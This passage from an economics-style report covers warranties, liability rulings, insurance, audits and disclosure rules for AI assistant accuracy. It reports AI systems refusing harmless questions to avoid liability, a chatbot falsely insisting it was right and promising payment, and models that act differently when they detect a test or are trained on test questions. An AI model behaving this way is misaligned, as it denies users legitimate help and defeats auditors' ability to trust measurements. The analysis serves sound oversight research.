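| Errors proved and claimed | Payout per claim | Reliable provider's cost | Unreliable provider's cost | Who offers the warranty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $50 | $20 | $100 | Reliable provider only |
| 10% | $50 | $10 | $50 | Both |
| 2% | $50 | $2 | $10 | Both |
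| 2% | $500 | $20 | $100 | Reliable provider only |

In the middle rows, even the unreliable provider can afford the promise, so users learn nothing from it. A guarantee on legal advice, for example, may sound generous but cost the provider almost nothing, because hardly anyone can check the advice.

Raising the payout to $500 restores the signal only if users are honest. If each provider also pays one false claim per 100 answers, warranty costs rise to $520 for the reliable provider and $600 for the unreliable one. The reliable provider must then charge at least $520 extra. An honest user who switches from the unreliable assistant gains only $420, made up of $400 from avoiding 8 errors and $20 in expected compensation, so the warranty isn't worth buying.

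A tenant who followed bad advice about a lease would have to show what the assistant said, that it was wrong, that they relied on it and that they lost money as a result. Showing what the assistant said can be difficult. In a case about Google's AI answers, the Berlin regional court LG Berlin II (2026) noted that the system writes a new text for every query, so nobody can be sure of reproducing an earlier one. Saved conversations make this easier, but it is still hard to prove that the advice caused the loss, because the tenant might have lost the dispute even with good advice.

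### Careless users and difficult questions

Users can also prevent some of the damage, for example by checking important answers. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, an error costs $50, and a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. Without a warranty, the user checks, because an unchecked answer costs $5 on average and a checked one costs $3 ($2 for the check and $1 for the errors it misses).

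If the provider repaid every loss, the user would stop checking, and the total cost per answer would rise from $3 to $5. If it repaid 40%, the user would still check, because checking would cost the user $2.60 per answer and not checking would cost $3. But the provider would then pay only 40 cents per answer and have little reason to reduce errors. Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross described this problem in 1985 as double moral hazard. Each side can cut its effort without the other seeing, so the best warranty usually covers only part of the loss.

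A warranty can also attract people with harder questions. Suppose the reliable assistant gets 2% of easy questions wrong and 12% of hard ones. People with hard questions gain most from a guarantee, and if they ask 60% of the questions, the error rate rises to 8%. The warranty then costs $80 per 100 answers and loses money at a price of $60. If the provider raises the price, people with easy questions leave, and the cost rises to $120. This is adverse selection with the roles reversed, because customers know how hard their questions are and the provider doesn't.

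A provider can limit the problem by guaranteeing only a narrow task. Intuit has long promised users of its tax software, TurboTax, that it will pay any penalty and interest they owe because of a calculation error. The tax authority establishes that a penalty is due and bills a specific amount, and the promise doesn't cover figures the customer entered wrongly. Disputes over a general assistant's answers are rarely this easy to settle.

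### What providers promise

The standard terms for AI assistants offer users almost no protection against wrong answers. In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI supplied ChatGPT "as is", told users not to rely on its output as a sole source of truth, and capped its liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 set the cap at $100 or six months' fees, and Google's general terms for US users in 2024 set it at $200 or 12 months' fees.

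OpenAI's terms cap its liability, so a tenant who paid $20 a month and lost a $3,000 deposit could recover at most $240, and only after showing that OpenAI was legally at fault. Consumer law overrides such caps in some countries. The caps also don't apply to people who never accepted the terms, such as someone whom an assistant falsely accuses of a crime.

Providers offer customers more protection on copyright. Between September 2023 and January 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers if a rights holder sued them over a model's output, and to pay the resulting costs. The protection applies only when an outsider makes a claim, and a customer generally loses it by deliberately copying a work or switching off safety features.

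A promise to cover copyright claims against customers avoids most of the problems with an accuracy warranty. Lawsuits are public and involve a specific sum, ordinary customers can do little to provoke one by accident, and the provider chose the training data. OpenAI has also promised some business customers that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, and server logs can show whether it has kept that promise. A provider could keep both promises even if its assistant often gave wrong answers.

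Some outside firms guarantee accuracy, though not for individual answers. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling warranties on AI products in 2023 and later added insurance through Lloyd's of London. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Armilla's policy pays if a model performs worse than the insurer originally expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, but doesn't pay automatically when the model makes a mistake.

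This kind of trigger removes much of the difficulty of proving errors. Suppose a provider agrees to pay $10,000 if its assistant scores below 90% on 200 test questions. An assistant that is truly 95% accurate would fail through bad luck about once in 900 tests, so the promise would cost its provider roughly $12 on average. An assistant that is 85% accurate would fail 97% of the time, which would cost about $9,700 on average. Because the test is fixed, no user has to prove an error, careless users don't affect the result, and difficult questions don't accumulate.

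The customer still has to trust the test, because a provider could train its model on similar questions. The payment compensates for a poor average score rather than for the particular answer that caused harm. If the test counts only right answers, the guarantee also rewards guessing, as most benchmarks do.

### Liability as a compulsory warranty

Users who overestimate an assistant's accuracy will also undervalue a warranty. Suppose they believe the unreliable assistant in the first example is wrong 2% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. They would expect a warranty to pay out $20 per 100 answers, but it would cost the provider $100, so they wouldn't pay enough to cover it. Spence argues for making producers liable, whether or not buyers ask for it, because buyers make this kind of misjudgment.

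A court that makes every provider pay for proven errors is effectively imposing a compulsory warranty. The warranty can't signal quality, because good and bad providers all have to give it. It can still change which assistants are profitable to sell, which would benefit users even if they had no idea which assistant was better. In the earlier example, supplying an unreliable assistant instead of a reliable one saved $15 a month per user. If each user asks 100 questions a month, the unreliable assistant leads to 1.6 more claims, so damages of about $9.40 per claim would cancel the saving. If users proved only 2% of errors, damages would have to be about $94 per claim.

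That calculation assumes that courts award damages for every proven error, whoever was at fault. The decisions so far are much narrower.

### The German rulings against Google

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on 28 May in a case brought by two related publishing companies. In January someone had searched Google for a company name together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete suggested. Google showed an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results. It began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. The AI had confused the publishers with unrelated businesses. None of the linked pages made the connection, and the source listed first didn't mention the publishers.

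Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it was responsible only once someone alerted it to an obvious violation. It also pointed to bad customer reviews of the publishers. The court held that the Overview was Google's own statement, because Google's AI had evaluated several pages and written a new answer in its own words. Under German law, whoever directly causes such an infringement has to stop, even if they were not at fault. The court prohibited 15 of the 19 statements the publishers had challenged, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

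Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The court replied that the Overview made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link. Participants studied by Ding and colleagues checked a citation in fewer than one in ten answers, which supports the court on this point.

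The ruling is an injunction and awards no damages. As a warranty, it resembles a promise to repair a fault after a complaint. The court did not decide whether Google has to check an Overview before anyone objects to it, because these publishers had already objected. They first wrote on 2 February, and Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address. They then used its online form, and three weeks after their first letter Google asked for more information. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal and that it considered the case to be about specific and narrow errors.

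On 24 September, a court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning in an interim order about Google's AI Mode, a part of its search service that writes longer answers. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to a senior doctor. Google refused to act on the doctor's complaint and then ignored or rejected a lawyer's letter. The court thought Google could easily have checked, and wrote that it would have discovered the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

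### American and Chinese cases

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that this was wrong. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order, in which the judge gave three separate reasons for rejecting Walters's claim.

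- A reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as fact.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it acted with the "actual malice" US law requires when a public figure sues.
- Walters had suffered no actual damages, as he admitted himself.

Walters argued that it was negligent to release a system that makes up false statements about people. As ABA Journal reported, the judge replied that publishers aren't negligent simply because they know they can make mistakes. She also relied on an expert's uncontested view that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors.

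Under a fault-based rule, neither provider in the first example pays anything if both give warnings and follow normal industry practice, even though one makes five times as many errors. The rule still deters providers from falling below the standard. But Eric Goldman's blog points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, and so will probably always meet it.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China took a similar approach in a case described in Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*. A chatbot gave a student false information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. The student sued for compensation. The court dismissed the claim, holding that an AI isn't a legal person and that the chatbot's promise therefore didn't bind the provider.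 The court also classed the chatbot as a service, which meant the provider was liable only if it was at fault. It found no fault because the provider had warned users about the chatbot's limits and taken steps against hallucinations. The student had also shown no actual harm.

The chatbot's promise was close to the warranty in Grossman's theory, but the chatbot had no money at stake and its provider had not agreed to anything. The promise was therefore no better evidence of reliability than a confident tone would have been.

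Several American cases against Google remain open. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court on 24 July denied Google's request to dismiss a suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely linked him to sexual assaults and to a white supremacist. The judge put off the new questions about AI and decided the request on ordinary defamation law, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Her ruling allows the case to continue but does not establish that the allegations are true.

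In Illinois, James Keene alleges that AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence. A judge let part of the case proceed in September, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Google had argued in January that, because of the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe that Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the reason for offering the feature, as the Munich judges noticed. It may still succeed in the United States, since the Georgia court accepted a similar argument.

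LTL LED, a Minnesota company, says it can show a large financial loss. It alleges that customers cancelled contracts after a Google tool falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and it is seeking more than $100 million. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

### Who can sue

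Most of these claimants were people or companies that an AI had made false and damaging statements about, and few were users who had acted on a wrong answer. People who read a false report of their own conviction know at once that it is wrong, so they detect nearly all such statements that reach them. They also never agreed to a liability cap. A tenant who gets bad advice about a lease may not notice the error, and the cap applies even if they do.

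Users have a better chance against a business that uses a chatbot for customer service. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy, but it argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and found for Moffatt in February 2024, and the airline had to pay about C$812. Moffatt could prove everything that a tenant would struggle to prove, because he had a screenshot of the advice and his loss was roughly the difference between two fares. The tribunal did not consider who had built the model.

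A direct claim by a user against an AI developer is harder, particularly over health. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led to a delay in seeking care that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If the case goes to trial, the parties will probably argue about what caused the delay as well as whether the advice was accurate.

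### When liability leads to refusals

A provider can avoid liability by making its assistant more accurate or by making it answer fewer questions. Suppose, as in the earlier threshold example, that a right answer is worth 1 unit to the user and a wrong one does 3 units of harm. The provider earns only 0.2 from each right answer, because most of the benefit goes to the user. It also pays for some share of the harm from wrong answers. The table applies these assumptions to the same 100 questions as before. Its last column excludes compensation.

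| Share of harm the provider pays for | Answering threshold | Answers given | True value of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.23 | 77 | −41 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 6 | 5.5 |

Full liability makes the assistant too cautious, because the provider pays for all of the harm but earns only a fifth of the benefit. The threshold is efficient when the provider also pays for only a fifth of the harm, so it can help, up to a point, if errors are hard to prove. No single rule suits all users, though. If a right answer to a free user earns the provider only 0.05, paying for a fifth of the harm raises the threshold to 0.92.

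This problem could not appear in Erlei's simulated markets, where a liability rule worked best, because the experts there could meet any customer's need if they spent enough. An AI assistant may not know the answer however much is spent.

Liability for defamation gives providers a reason to avoid questions about people. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison for bribery. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write Hood's name or the names of several other people. This kept ChatGPT from making further false statements about Hood, but it also blocked correct information about him and did not make its other answers more accurate.

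### How insurers are responding

Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that AI exclusions are spreading through two kinds of insurance that a business might expect to cover its AI assistant's mistakes. General liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and some harms such as defamation, and errors and omissions insurance covers faulty professional work. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, had introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

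Many other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that this could lead to disputes over claims, and that insurers were split on coverage and had no clear standard. Even a policy that covers AI may set a low limit for it. In 2025, the Financial Times described one that offered $5 million of cover in total but only $25,000 for AI-related liability.

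Insurers worry particularly about correlated losses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $50,000 claim every year. If the firms' mistakes are unrelated, the insurer should expect 10 claims a year, costing $500,000, and the chance of more than 20 in a given year is below 1 in 500. Suppose instead that all 1,000 firms use the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that harms all of them. The average cost is still $500,000 a year, but a faulty update would cost the insurer $50 million at once. Three companies serve most users of AI assistants, so the second case is a real possibility for errors that come from the model itself.

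The Munich ruling also affects insurers as users of AI, since they have put language models into customer chatbots, claims summaries and underwriting tools. *What the Munich Google ruling means for insurers* (Lucas, 2026) calls the decision "a preview" for the American industry. But the court relied heavily on the fact that Google had published a new statement about a third party, so an insurer would not necessarily be liable for every mistake in an internal summary.

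A measured error rate can strongly affect the terms of specialist cover. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it and compares its later performance with that assessment, so the result determines when the policy pays out and presumably affects the premium. Other insurers check whether a company meets a safety standard, which is weaker evidence of how often its assistant is wrong.

An insured warranty also works as a signal of reliability only if premiums depend on error rates. In the first example, guaranteeing 100 answers cost the reliable provider $20 and the unreliable one $100. Suppose both can insure the guarantee for $60, the average of their costs. If the warranty brings in slightly more than $60, the unreliable provider can afford to offer it too, and users can no longer tell the two apart. The reliable provider would save $40 by paying its own claims, but the insurer would then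 cover only the unreliable provider and lose $40 per 100 answers. An insurer can prevent this by measuring error rates and charging the reliable provider $20 and the unreliable one $100. Unlike most users, it has enough money at stake to pay for the testing.

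## Third-party audits and certification

A certifier runs tests similar to those of an insurer that measures error rates, but it gives users the results, which the insurer has no need to share. In the earlier example, reliable providers needed $20 a month per user and left the market once they made up less than half of it. If users trusted a certificate, a certified provider could charge up to $30 however many poor assistants were on sale. The provider would gain from certification as long as the certificate cost less than $10 a month per user. One test can also serve every user, so it can be far more thorough than any test a five-person office could afford.

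### How much a certifier reveals

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a certifier with no rivals earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum. Even with this policy, it can keep a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose the values of products to buyers are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Products cost nothing to supply, and each seller knows what its own product is worth. A certifier that reports exact values earns the most by charging $50. The better half of the sellers pay, so it earns an average of $25 per seller. If it instead gives every applicant the same certificate, and buyers assume that anything uncertified is worthless, a certified product sells for the average value of $50. Every seller will then pay almost $50 for the certificate, so the certifier earns almost twice as much, but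 buyers learn nothing about quality from the certificate. If some products did more harm than good, the certifier would reject only those.

Excluding the worst products still helps prevent the market collapse that Zhang and colleagues modelled, but the benefit can be small. If the worst product is worth $20 and buyers pay 10% more than the average product's value, that average settles at about $22.

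A pass mark also gives companies no reason to improve beyond it. If a certificate requires an error rate below 5%, users can't tell an assistant with a 4% error rate from one with a 1% error rate, and the company that paid for the improvement gains no customers. This problem doesn't arise from adverse selection alone, which takes quality as given. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when producers choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal information to create incentives.

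More precise certificates don't always leave buyers better informed. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, model a seller who learns its own quality only by buying a test. An AI company is in a similar position if it doesn't know its assistant's error rate in everyday use. Buyers can't distinguish a seller that skipped the test from one that took it and hid a bad result. A profit-seeking certifier sells a precise test at a price that only some sellers will pay, and those with bad results hide them. A regulator can get more information to buyers by grouping all the low results together and reporting only the higher ones exactly, because every seller then buys the test and publishes the result.

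Asseyer and Weksler note that credit ratings have about 20 grades and only about half of US municipal bonds are rated. The Energy Star label for efficient appliances has three possible outcomes and covers 96% of the US dishwasher market. The comparison fits their theory but doesn't prove it, since bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways. Coarse labels also conceal detail that the certifier already has. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) report in *Coarse Grades* that bodies that award pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential.

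### When sellers choose who rates them

Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) studied the agencies that gave top ratings to mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis, and concluded that competition can make the market less efficient, even though two ratings contain more information than one. In their model, a company selling an investment asks an agency for a rating, sees the result, and pays only if it decides to publish it. With two agencies, the company can ask both and publish only the better rating.

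Lizzeri's model and Bolton and colleagues' later model reach different conclusions because Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a rule about what they reveal, and the rating agencies in the later model don't. Some investors in the later model also take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues show that agencies inflate ratings most in boom times, when more investors are trusting and fewer failures expose bad ratings. Users who take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy would probably take a certificate at face value too.

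A provider can get a misleading pass by shopping for ratings, even if every tester is honest. Suppose an assistant falls short of a standard but has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. If its provider hires five testers who use different questions and publishes only the best result, that result will be a pass 67% of the time. Companies that tested many private versions on Chatbot Arena benefited from the same kind of selection.

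In 2008 New York's attorney general and the three main credit rating agencies agreed that companies would pay for a rating in advance, whatever it turned out to be. Bolton and colleagues conclude that this removes the reward for generous ratings but doesn't stop companies from shopping for the best one, so agencies would also have to disclose every rating they produce. Guaranteed payment also gives an agency less reason to invest in accurate methods, so somebody has to oversee those methods.

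### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that such changes work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed those terms for a random half of 473 plants.

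| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |
| False reports that pollution was within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

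A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so evidently many auditors working on the ordinary terms were not taking all the readings. They often reported figures just below the legal limit. Under the rules, dishonest auditors could already lose their licence, but that had not stopped them.

Some audit firms worked under the old and reformed terms at the same time, and reported more honestly under the reformed ones. Differences between honest and dishonest firms therefore can't explain the result. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one. But reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

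Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, since plants responded to honest reports only where those reports would cost them money. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, and in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

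### What would work for AI companies

Most of the Gujarat reforms could apply to AI. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the auditors and reward them for accuracy.

Audits of AI assistants would be easier to recheck than the pollution audits in Gujarat, where a plant's pollution could change in the ten days or so between an audit and the second visit. An assistant's saved answers don't change, so a second grader can mark the same ones. This would catch careless or dishonest marking, but not a biased choice of questions.

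Assigning auditors at random would be harder. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and each has to spend time learning how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know the client is expensive.

The biggest difference is that no regulator penalizes a company whose assistant gets too many answers wrong, so an honest audit would improve assistants only if customers acted on it. A law firm might cancel its contract after a bad report, but someone with a free account might never hear about it.

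### How many answers an auditor has to grade

Suppose one assistant gets 2% of its answers wrong and another gets 3% wrong. The second makes half as many errors again, which is an important difference in medicine or law. An auditor wants a test that finds a difference between equally good assistants only 5% of the time (the significance level) and detects this real difference 80% of the time (the power). With p₁ and p₂ as the two error rates, the number of answers to grade for each assistant is about

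n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to roughly 3,800.

| Error rates | Graded answers per assistant |
|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 135 |
| 2% and 5% | 585 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% and 2.5% | 13,800 |

Halving the difference between two assistants' error rates roughly quadruples the number of answers that must be graded to tell them apart, so tests get more expensive as assistants improve and the differences shrink. If an expert charges $20 to grade an answer, comparing an assistant that gets 2% of answers wrong with one that gets 3% wrong costs about $150,000. A company that tests assistants on 500 old customer questions could identify a very poor one, but not the better of two good ones.

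Asking both assistants the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. In the best case, the weaker assistant fails every question that the stronger one fails, plus a few more, and about 780 questions are enough. If their errors are unrelated, using the same questions does not reduce that number.

Graders also make mistakes, which matter most when the assistants' errors are rare. Suppose a grader misses 10% of wrong answers and marks 1% of right answers as wrong. An assistant with a true error rate of 2% then appears to have a rate of 2.8%, and one with a true rate of 3% appears to have a rate of 3.7%. More than a third of the first assistant's apparent errors are right answers that the grader marked wrong, and the auditor now needs about 6,200 answers from each assistant to tell them apart.

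An auditor also has to report abstentions, because an assistant can lower its error rate by declining anything difficult.

### Why a certified assistant may disappoint

A large sample reduces the effect of chance on an audit, but the result is still biased if an assistant was trained on some of the test questions. If an assistant with a 3% error rate has seen 40% of the questions during training and gets all of those right, its measured error rate drops to 1.8%, and it looks better than a rival with a 2% error rate that has seen none of them. An auditor can prevent this by using secret questions, but needs new ones for each round because the provider receives every question sent to its assistant.

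A company could also have its assistant work harder whenever a question looks like part of a test. Factories in Gujarat had a similar opportunity, because auditors booked their visits in advance and a plant could run its pollution controls on the day. An auditor of AI can disguise its tests by using ordinary accounts and mixing the test questions with everyday requests, but that may not be enough if the model itself behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of outside tests run shortly before a model's release. Audits of billing have limits too. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) found in *Strategic Self-Consistency* that even the best possible statistical audit cannot catch all overcharging.

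A certificate describes only the model that the auditor tested. Google released four Flash models in 106 days, and each would have needed a new audit. Retesting requires somewhat fewer answers than a first comparison, because the auditor may already know the old error rate precisely. In that case, about 1,750 answers are enough to detect a rise from 2% to 3%.

Averages also hide differences between subjects. An assistant with a 2% error rate overall might get 11% of legal questions wrong and 1% of the rest, if a tenth of its questions are legal. A tenant with a legal question needs to know the 11% rate. To detect a one-percentage-point gap in each of ten subjects, an auditor comparing two assistants needs about 38,000 graded answers from each. Even if the two assistants were identical, there would be a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference in at least one subject.

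### Who checks AI companies now

The most ambitious current arrangements concern safety rather than everyday accuracy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access to the company. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators with this kind of access, known as embedded evaluators, can watch a model during training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four such organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

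Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic from August to October, though the company gave METR free use of its models. Working without payment removes the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. But Anthropic still chose its evaluator, and it controls the access METR needs to do this work.

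Anthropic has some control over what METR publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

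SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The criticism about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

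Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes in the same document that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Companies can also seek certification. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, including how it assesses risks and assigns responsibility, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. AIUC-1, a 2025 standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer to measuring reliability because it calls for outside testing for hallucinations. The company also arranges insurance for AI agents. An insurer that relied on these certificates would want them to be strict,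 since it would pay for errors that the tests missed.

| Arrangement | What it examines | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Safety risks and practices | METR, with free model use from Anthropic | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models' behaviour and safeguards | Both companies | No agreed standard yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI systems | The company seeking the certificate | Mostly that company |
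| AIUC-1 | Safeguards on AI agents, including against hallucination | The company seeking the certificate | Mostly that company |
| Artificial Analysis and NewsGuard | Answers to test questions | The testers, which sell data and services | The testers |

Only the independent testers in the last row regularly publish how often named assistants are wrong, and they choose their own questions. Artificial Analysis uses difficult questions and NewsGuard uses false news stories it collects, so neither test represents what people ask on an ordinary day. The companies have those everyday questions, so an embedded evaluator could in principle grade a random sample of real conversations, with names and other personal details removed. This is not the main purpose of any of the announced arrangements.

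### Checking the claims of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software, have started to hand work to one another. The common systems for this let an agent list its skills but not how often it succeeds, so an agent that summarises contracts badly can post the same description as one that does it well. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, June 2026) proposes that agents publish claims that others can check. An agent might state that it summarises a certain type of clause correctly 91% of the time, and name the test, the number of questions, the date and the model version. The claim would expire after 30 days or when the model changed.

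An outside tester would run the test and sign a record of the results, called an attestation. Mittal wants these records in a public log so that anyone can repeat the test and expose a dishonest tester. A tester could also post a deposit that it would lose if a repeat test showed it had inflated a score. This would work much like the repeat checks and accuracy bonus in Gujarat.

The proposal relies on Spence's principle that a false signal must cost more than it earns. Suppose appearing reliable is worth $20 a month per user to a provider, as in the earlier example, and a genuine attestation costs a reliable provider $2. Mittal shows that users can tell reliable providers from unreliable ones only if the same attestation would cost an unreliable provider at least $18 more, or $20 in total.

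Remembering agents' past failures can help deter cheating. Mittal roughly estimates that an agent that expects to keep working with others loses, on average, 1.9 times the monthly gain from cheating if it has a 10% chance of exposure each month and values next month's income at 95% of this month's. With a 2% chance, the loss is only 0.38 times the gain, so cheating is still profitable. Agents that can return under a new name lose nothing.

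Mittal simulated the idea with agents that were right either 92% or 55% of the time. Without attestations, almost every provider stopped investing in reliability and average accuracy fell to 55%. When faking an attestation cost 1.5 times what it earned, accuracy stayed near 92%. The simulation involved no language models and assumed that somebody could always tell right answers from wrong ones, so it illustrates the theory but does not test it.

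Attestations would be especially useful where agents work in sequence. If three agents are each right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the final result is right only about 61% of the time. The user sees only the last agent's answer. With trustworthy accuracy figures for each step, the coordinating agent could choose more reliable agents or add a check.

The main weakness of a public test, which anyone can repeat, is that anyone can also train a model on it. An unreliable provider could then pass the test for far less than $18 a user. Secret questions are harder to cheat on, but they bring back the need to trust the tester. A tester could publish its questions after each round and write new ones for the next, although that would be expensive if every claim expired after 30 days. Mittal also concedes that a public log would reveal invented results but not a biased choice of questions,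 and that a provider and a tester could profit for a while by colluding.

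## Disclosure mandates

A disclosure mandate requires every provider to publish specified facts about its assistant, so a provider can no longer commission an audit and keep a result it dislikes private. In theory the mandate should hardly be necessary, because competition would force almost every provider to publish those facts anyway.

### Why silence should expose the worst assistant

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of assistant, worth $30, $20 and $10 a month, and users can't tell them apart. Each provider can prove its assistant's quality at no cost. If nobody does, users will pay the average value of $20. Providers of the best assistants can get $30 by publishing their proof, so they do. Users then know that a provider that publishes nothing has one of the other two kinds, so the price it can charge falls.

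| Assistants whose providers stay silent | Most a user will pay for one | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| $30, $20 and $10 | $20 | Providers of the $30 assistant |
| $20 and $10 | $15 | Providers of the $20 assistant |
| $10 only | $10 | Nobody |

By the end of the process economists call unravelling, users can infer as much from a provider's silence as from a published score. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981. Grossman's reasoning about warranties follows the same steps.

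None of the three leading AI assistants shows its error rate for legal or medical questions beside its answers, yet hundreds of millions of people use them. If unravelling worked in this market, users would assume the worst of any assistant that didn't publish such a rate.

### Where unravelling stops

One obstacle to disclosure is its cost. If proving quality costs $6 a month per user, providers of the best assistant still gain by disclosing, but a provider of the $20 assistant would spend $6 to raise its price from $15 to $20, so it doesn't disclose. Users then pay $15 for either of the remaining kinds without knowing which one they have.

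The argument also assumes that false claims are impossible. If anyone can announce a 1% error rate and nobody can check it, the announcement doesn't help users tell reliable assistants from unreliable ones.

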